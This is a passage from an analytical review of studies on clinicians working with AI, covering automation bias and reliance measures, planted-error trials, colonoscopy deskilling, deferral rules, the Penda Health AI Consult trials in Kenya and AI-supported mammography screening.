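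The grader, which consisted of two Gemini models, seems reliable at detecting whether a plan contains a given action. Its agreement with physicians had a weighted kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. McKinney and colleagues advise using a grader from a different family than the model it judges, because LLMs can give higher scores to their own family's output. Here the assistant came from OpenAI and the grader from Google, and OpenAI's models still scored highest when Anthropic's Claude did the grading. But agreement on what a plan contains does not show that the list of actions was right, or that a higher score would leave a patient healthier.

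Practice could improve or worsen the results. Each physician could use AI in at most four cases, which left little time to get used to it. Physicians who work with an assistant every day may learn what to ask it, but they may also learn to accept its answers without reading them. The participants were volunteers, and 47 of the 101 already used AI daily or often, so physicians in general might gain less at first. The cases were puzzling but mostly not urgent, and came from outpatient care, so we can infer little from them about an emergency department at night. Trials in working clinics, such as one in Kenya, can test how clinicians and AI perform together when patients are present.

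## How often do clinicians catch the AI's errors, and what helps them?

A fair measure of how well clinicians catch an AI's errors must include both how often they reject its advice when it is wrong and how often they accept it when it is right. Otherwise, a clinician who rejected everything would get a perfect score while gaining nothing from the AI. In 2023, Schemmer and others proposed a pair of measures that cover both, using only cases where the clinician and the AI first gave different answers and one of them was right.

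Relative AI reliance (RAIR) shows how often clinicians accept good advice:

RAIR = times the clinician switched to the AI's right answer / times the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) shows how often they resist bad advice:

RSR = times the clinician kept her right answer / times the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures. A reviewer who always copied the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who switched at random in 40% of disagreements would have a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60%. The two scores therefore add up to about 100% for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and a higher total is a sign that the reviewer can.

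### 736 decisions about skin disease

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that hospitals can install on their own computers, though newer models outperform it.

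The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. They switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only the AI was right (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right (relative self-reliance, or RSR). These rates would total 100% if the physicians had switched equally often for good and bad advice. They totaled 129%, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

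The published counts also allow a comparison with the AI alone:

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

Adding the first two rows gives 644 decisions, so the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. Chanda and colleagues don't report this figure, but it is consistent with their statement that physicians with CORA were no more accurate than CORA alone. The oversight effect was therefore about minus five percentage points. This estimate is more direct than those from the GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 trials because these physicians saw exactly the answers that the AI gave alone.

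RAIR and RSR were almost the same, but the AI was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements. The physicians therefore failed to adopt the AI's right answer 61 times, but gave up a right answer because of bad advice only 17 times. They also gave up six right answers that the AI had agreed with, which may have been slips or second thoughts.

Review improves on the AI alone only if the right answers that clinicians save outnumber those they throw away:

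RSR × cases only the clinician had right > (1 − RAIR) × cases only the AI had right

In this study, the left side of the condition is 31 and the right side is 61. Resisting every piece of bad advice would have raised the left side only to 48. At their actual RSR, the physicians would have needed a RAIR above 82% to meet the condition. The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, because there are fewer cases that only the clinician gets right.

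The study had no group that answered twice without the AI, so some of the improvement might have come from physicians reconsidering their answers. Reconsidering seems unlikely to explain much of it, since the physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers on questions the AI also got wrong. But those may have been the hardest questions.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The physicians' reactions depended heavily on whether they thought the cited passages supported the AI's answer.

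| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted the AI's right answer | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were right to pay attention to the citations. CORA was correct 92.9% of the time on questions where most of the physicians saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% of the time on the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to distinguish a passage about the right disease or drug from one that answered the question.

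The citations may not have caused these changes of mind, because the physicians judged the support themselves and it was not randomly assigned. They also gave their ratings after seeing the AI's answer, so a physician who already leaned towards that answer may have found a passage convincing when a more sceptical colleague would have dismissed it. The numbers are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in an LLM's answers even when the citations were random. This makes a causal effect more plausible, though the people were not experts and the experiment measured their stated trust, not their decisions.

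In the second row of the table, physicians who saw no support resisted nearly all of the bad advice, but when they disagreed with the AI, it was right 50 times and they were right 25 times. Their scepticism saved 23 right answers and made them miss 33. A physician who copied the AI would have done better in both rows.

That would be a dangerous rule for real patients. These were examination questions with a single best answer, and the researchers included only those for which CORA had rated the material it found as sufficient. An AI may be much less reliable when a patient's history is incomplete or no guideline fits.

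### Deliberately wrong advice

Questions that an AI gets wrong may be harder for everyone, which complicates any study of its natural errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors and choosing at random who sees them.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part in 2022 and early 2023. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Compared with working without AI, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations, but 11.3 points lower with a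 systematically biased model.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions, hoping this would help them notice the bias, but the explanations did not remove the harm. Explanations may also add little when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced each prediction. The gain from adding explanations could easily be due to chance.

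One reason may be that such an explanation shows where the model found its evidence but not whether its conclusion follows. The clinician still has to decide whether a highlighted patch of lung is pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart. Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

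Another possible safeguard is training clinicians to question AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an LLM released in 2024. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

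The physicians scored 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when the advice was flawed on three of the six cases, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The loss on those three cases may have been about twice as large, because the 14 points are an average over all six. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

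These results show that physicians can still be prone to automation bias after 20 hours of training. They don't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Every group also worked with the AI, so part of the 14-point gap may come from help that the second group didn't get, rather than from harm caused by the errors. Jabbour and colleagues had a baseline without AI, so their result is clearer evidence that bad advice leaves clinicians worse off than no advice.

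### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also trust AI too little, a problem that warnings about automation bias can obscure. In the dermatology study, they missed more than three times as many right answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice.

Earlier experiments with radiologists had similar results. In 2023, Agarwal and others found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. In 2024, Yu and others found that the effect of AI help varied widely between radiologists, and that experience poorly predicted who would benefit. Both experiments used older image models, so they are better evidence about radiologists' behaviour than about what AI can add today.

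A nurse can reasonably dismiss most of an AI's alerts if she has learned from experience that only one in 20 is right. The dermatologists had no such experience, because nobody told them after each question whether the AI had been right. They could not have known that when they disagreed with the AI and one side was right, it was the AI 78% of the time. The order of feedback can also mislead people, since those who see an AI make mistakes early on may distrust it afterwards.

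Physicians' trust may also lag behind as models improve. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians evaluated analyses of clinical cases by LLMs and by other physicians. They saw LLMs with higher scores on standard medical tests as more capable, but each further rise in scores made less difference. If physicians see little difference between a good model and an excellent one, they may override both equally often. They may also be right, if the tests exaggerate the difference.

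### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The evidence so far concerns decisions that clinicians make while seeing an AI's advice. Using AI regularly might also change how they work without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a change at four centres in Poland (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre to let the doctors get used to the software.

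The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in practice.

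The study's weak point is its comparison of two periods. After the AI was installed, the date determined which patients had it, but the installation itself was not randomised. At almost the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier and withdrawn the instrument faster, which would have given them less time to see a growth. Nobody recorded withdrawal times, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this omission may be important.

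Colonoscopies with AI in the second period found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without AI in the same period and 28.4% before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because AI has already made the doctors worse at the unassisted colonoscopies used for comparison. The simpler explanation is that fewer patients in the second period had adenomas, which would have lowered both rates. Zhou thinks the suggestion about trials is hard to support without checking whether doctors in their comparison groups had used AI.

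The fall also varied between centres. Rates calculated from the published counts fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre that started highest, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the one that started lowest. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, as the researchers acknowledge. Clinicians found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a modest drop in detection.

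Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp in three months. Budzyń and colleagues propose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which physicians were worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. A lapse in attention might disappear within days of removing the software, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

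*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study. A team in Norway has since examined the question in a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial includes doctors with different levels of experience and measures the share of colonoscopies in which they find a polyp of at least 5 mm. For now, the Polish result is a good reason to run such trials, but it isn't enough to conclude that AI makes doctors worse.

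### Separating learning from dependence

A trial could answer the question by comparing clinicians with different histories of AI use in the same month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the comparisons it would need. Imagine the following results in the sixth month of a trial:

| Clinicians' use of AI | Right answers in month six |
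|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time in month six | 80% |
| Every month | 76% |
| Every month until month five, then none | 66% |

First-time users do ten points better than clinicians who have never had the AI, which is the immediate effect. Long-term users do four points worse than first-time users, which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. The global effect is the sum of the two, so long-term users do six points better than clinicians who have never had the AI. Clinicians who have just lost the AI do four points worse than those who never had it. This is the skilling effect, and it is negative because they have become worse at working alone. It would be positive if the AI had taught them something.

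An ordinary trial that compared constant use with no use would detect the gain of six points but neither loss. A trial that switches the AI on and off between cases can be more misleading, because the unassisted decisions come from people who used the AI an hour earlier. In the example, it might compare roughly 76% with 66% and show a gain of ten points instead of six. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this problem in the colonoscopy trials. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

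A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would randomly assign clinicians to have the AI throughout, never have it, gain it partway through or lose it partway through. Clinicians would gain or lose it at different dates. At each date, researchers could compare new users, long-term users, clinicians who have just lost the AI and clinicians who have never had it. Changes in the patients or the workload would affect all of these groups, so researchers could not mistake them for a loss of skill the way they could in Poland.

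The design needs many clinicians. A trial with six monthly periods has 12 groups: constant use, no use, five starting dates and five stopping dates. With 19 endoscopists, most groups would have only one or two people. The method also assumes that nobody updates the model during the trial and that one clinician's use of the AI does not affect another's decisions, which may be untrue in a department where colleagues discuss their cases.

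A negative habituation effect could mean that clinicians had begun to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore all of it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. RAIR and RSR could also help, because growing over-reliance would raise RAIR and lower RSR, while growing neglect would do the reverse. Measuring RAIR and RSR requires clinicians to record their own answer before they see the AI's, at least for a sample of cases.

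### Answering first

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's is also the simplest proposed remedy for automation bias. In theory, clinicians who have committed to an answer will compare it with the AI's instead of just accepting the AI's. The evidence for this is weak. In the trial by Everett and others, physicians who answered before consulting the AI did no better than those who saw its answer first. Every physician in the dermatology study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. They might have given up more if they had seen the AI's answer first, but the study had no group that did.

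Writing down a diagnosis first could also make physicians more likely to overlook correct AI advice, because they may be reluctant to abandon their own answer. This might be one reason the dermatologists missed 61 chances to adopt a right answer. A hospital that asks doctors to answer first should therefore track both RAIR and RSR.

The practice provides cleaner training data and makes clinicians keep practising diagnosis, which may protect their skill, though nobody has shown this in a trial. These are better reasons for it than its effect on accuracy.

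### Showing how reliable the advice is

Physicians would find it easier to spot the AI's errors if they were warned which answers were doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a warning with 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

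Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red signal. Each rating was an average from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers randomised the remedy. But they tested both parts together, so the gain might come entirely from the coloured signal. Other LLMs may also be better at spotting planted errors than natural ones. ChatGPT did not make the planted errors, so the LLMs rating its advice were not especially likely to share them. A natural error may come from a gap in the medical literature that all of the models learned from, in which case the other LLMs could share the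 error and the signal would be green. An overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether the warnings made physicians reject more of the good advice too, which a hospital would want to know.

If other LLMs can detect the errors, it may be better for them to correct the recommendation before a physician sees it. A warning makes more sense when they can detect a doubtful answer but can't identify the right one.

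Citations need a similar warning. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should display a notice when a search finds little, and mark which passages establish the answer and which are only on the same topic. They would also require an explicit check before a physician changes her answer. They have not yet tested any of these ideas. The first two are meant to prevent errors like the 15 cases in which physicians abandoned a right answer because a passage seemed convincing. The third might also prevent some of these errors, but it would probably discourage some of the 110 corrections too.

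### Letting a rule choose who decides

All of these remedies still depend on the clinician knowing when to trust the AI. A deferral rule avoids this by deciding in advance who handles each case. It sends a case to the clinician when her expected error is lower than the model's at that level of confidence:

expected error of the clinician at confidence s < expected error of the model at confidence s

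Engineers estimate both error rates from past cases with a known diagnosis, in which the clinicians worked without the AI. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such cases:

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 12 | 48 | Model |
| Medium | 300 | 54 | 45 | Clinician |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 20 | Clinician |

The model alone makes 106 errors and the clinicians alone make 113. With the rule, they make 77 together (12 + 45 + 20). This is synergy, because the total is fewer than either makes alone, and nobody had to judge whether to accept advice. If some errors are more serious than others, engineers can compare expected harm instead of error counts.

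The rule works only if the model's confidence identifies the cases where clinicians are more accurate than the model. In the dermatology study, the AI was right more often than the physicians whether or not they saw citation support, so a rule based on citation support instead of confidence would have sent every question to the AI. The rule also can't catch errors that the model makes confidently, such as the 12 in the first row. The hospital must also test the rule on new cases, because the difference between 54 and 45 errors in the example's medium group could easily be chance.

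CoDoC, which Google researchers described in 2023, is a well-known system of this kind. It uses a model's confidence scores, clinicians' past decisions and the true diagnoses to learn when to rely on the model and when to defer to a clinician. The researchers tested it on stored cases, including mammograms. Such a test can show that a rule would have divided past cases well between the model and clinicians, but it assumes that clinicians will keep making the same errors when the rule is in use.

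That assumption is doubtful. In the example, the clinicians would no longer see the 600 easiest cases, and disease might be much more common in the other 400. They might become more alert, or they might start to report disease in healthy patients. New doctors would also have fewer normal cases to learn from. The Dutch hospital's chest X-ray product applies a simple version of such a rule in daily work, but the study of it had no comparison group. A prospective trial would have to randomise patients or departments to the rule or to ordinary review, and count errors in all cases, including those that no clinician read.

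A hospital that adopts a rule would still need blinded readings of a random sample of the model's cases. These readings would also give clinicians some practice on ordinary cases, but they would be slow to show that the model was getting worse. If the 1,000 cases in the example were a month's work, a 5% sample of the model's 600 would be 30 cases a month. Over a year, an unchanged model would make about seven errors in the sample, and one whose error rate had doubled would make about 14.

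## Do patients fare better when clinicians work with AI?

Most of the experiments described so far scored clinicians' answers to written cases or stored images. Measuring whether patients recover requires far more participants. The largest study described here that tried to do so with an LLM took place at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work largely on their own, often with no specialist to ask.

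### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda's software, AI Consult, checks the electronic record while the clinical officer fills it in. Each time she finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she may ignore. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge, but she can still keep her original decision.

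*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the introduction of AI Consult at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the software to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. For the results on errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

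In the main period, from March onwards, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than visits without it, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

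AI Consult made little difference until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. In February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed a keen user at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. In the group using AI Consult, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software ran without showing clinicians its alerts.

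The study's main weakness is that the physicians rated notes rather than the care itself. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer could seem careless to the raters. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The raters also disagreed a lot, with a kappa of 0.22 on whether a visit contained a treatment error. OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the raters.

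Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of the patients did not answer.

Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of the care they had received. Of those who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because patients may be satisfied with an antibiotic they don't need.

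### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a larger test of patients' outcomes began at 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 consenting patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

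Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing whose officers had the AI. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians judged each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the AI. But after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues found 23% lower odds with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

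### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The randomisation balanced the number of officers in each group but not the number of patients each group saw at each clinic. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the AI and 90 saw one with it. At Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329, and at Zimmerman 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients had the AI, perhaps because those patients are sicker, the raw totals will make care with the AI look worse even if the AI helps.

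An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The AI prevents a fifth of the failures at each clinic, but the total is higher with the AI because most of the patients treated with it went to clinic B, where failures are more common. An analysis that adjusts for clinic would show the benefit because it compares patients within each clinic.

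Differences between clinics are the most likely explanation for the trial's result. But the analysis also adjusted for the individual officer, so a few officers with unusually high failure rates could have had a similar effect.

The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it does not show a benefit that the raw result concealed. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Splitting the officers evenly within each clinic, as Penda had done in the earlier study, would have made the raw result easier to interpret.

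### What a 2% failure rate does to a trial

The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but few interventions in primary care are likely to work that well.

If AI Consult prevented a fifth of failures, the expected number of failures among about 4,650 patients in each group would be 93 without the AI and 74 with it, a difference of 19. With the researchers' allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer, the difference would have to reach about 31 to be statistically significant. The trial would therefore have had only about a one in five chance of detecting a benefit that most health services would want.

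The result still makes large effects unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The data on deaths and hospital admissions are weaker still. In an analysis planned after the trial, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were hospitalized (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94). The true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

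The researchers decided against extending the trial because detecting a modest change in such rare events could have required more than 100,000 patients. One of them, Bilal Mateen, gave a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

Trials can be smaller where patients are sicker, because more of them have the outcome being measured. A trial that randomises individual patients needs about 35,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% relative reduction in an outcome that affects 2% of patients, but only about 6,400 if the outcome affects 10%. A hospital ward is therefore a more practical place than a primary care clinic to test whether AI saves lives, though a result from a ward would not show whether AI helps patients with coughs and rashes.

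### Better notes, similar outcomes

Six Kenyan family physicians graded 2,000 of the trial's records. With AI Consult, the odds of a better grade were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

One reason outcomes did not clearly improve may be that many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If nine in ten patients with a cough recover on their own, a better treatment plan can help at most one in ten. The 14-day follow-up was also too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure, for example.

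Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a good treatment plan may partly be the AI's text. Agweyu and colleagues found little difference in the particular decisions they examined. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had AI Consult and 79% when they did not. They diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with AI Consult and 5.5% of those they assessed without it. Neither difference was clear, though some groups were small, and only 315 patients in total had a high fever.

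Spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with AI Consult, by $0.15 per patient. This saving is larger than the LLM's running cost of $0.04 per patient, but the comparison leaves out the cost of building the software, training staff and maintaining the system.

The comparison may also have understated the AI's benefit, because some of the officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study and may have kept good habits from it. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the AI, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. They see this as evidence of learning, and it may be, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that avoid a red result.

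### Red alerts that officers did not follow

The expert panel also examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' responses unjustified.

Even if the panel objected to all 232 refusals, it still objected to 484 responses in which the officer had followed at least some of the advice. The most common failure was therefore probably following only part of the advice, such as ordering a recommended test but keeping an unnecessary prescription. Physicians in the GPT-5.4 trial also left out many of the AI's appropriate suggestions.

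As in the dermatology study, ignoring good advice was a greater danger here than automation bias. There were 918 appropriate alerts and 42 doubtful ones, so an officer's refusals would have done more good than harm only if she was very good at spotting the bad ones. These numbers only cover cases where the AI raised an alert. Clinicians have to catch the problems it misses without one, and Korom and colleagues describe three patients whose problems AI Consult missed, including a woman who received an unsafe medicine in early pregnancy.

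Some of the refusals are reasonable. The officer has examined the patient, while the panel and the AI had only the notes. An alert can also come too late, after the officer has explained the plan to the patient or sent him to the pharmacy. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds about half of the recommendations helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong. A panel can rate advice that isn't wrong as safe and appropriate even if following it would not help the patient.

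The trial offered no incentives for using AI Consult, whereas coaching was associated with the larger gains in the earlier study. Median consultations in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the earlier study, clinicians took 16 minutes with the AI and 13 without it, and most of the extra time was spent on visits with many alerts. The two studies may have measured time differently, but officers in the trial seem to have put less effort into using the AI's advice. A trial comparing AI Consult with and without coaching could test whether more effort would help patients.

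### Breast screening with fewer human readings

Trials in breast screening are larger and test more specialised AI, which reads images instead of notes. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening supported by AI.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms had a single reader and that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

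The trial therefore both added an AI and removed the second radiologist from most readings, so its result reflects the combined effect of the two changes. Any extra cancers found with the AI's help would be offset by any missed for lack of a second radiologist. Measuring the two effects separately would require another group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's help.

The final analysis compared rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These rates are a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, some of which would never have harmed the woman. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

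The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and it did. The rate of interval cancers was also 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 cancers instead of 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers overstates the result. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive, and 21% fewer large ones. These results are encouraging but are based on even fewer women.

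Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without AI. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* regards this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. There is some reason for caution, because AI screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers were therefore growing too slowly to cause symptoms in that time. Some would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. If the AI group has fewer cancers at the next screening, early detection is a better explanation than overdiagnosis.

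MASAI shows most clearly that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers. That matters to a health service short of radiologists. Whether it also reduces deaths from breast cancer is a separate question, and those deaths take many years to appear.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM, a German study, was over four times the size of MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on mammograms from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

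After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the other. As in Kenya, the adjustment reversed the direction of one result. The raw recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

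Adjustment matters more here because the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, and they used it more often for those the software had marked as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the software's verdict and for which radiologists did the reading. They also tested their method on a comparison where there should have been no effect and found almost none. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out that radiologists based their choices on something nobody recorded.

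Radiologists using AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but about 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that radiologists find more cancers with AI, but weaker evidence that women benefit.

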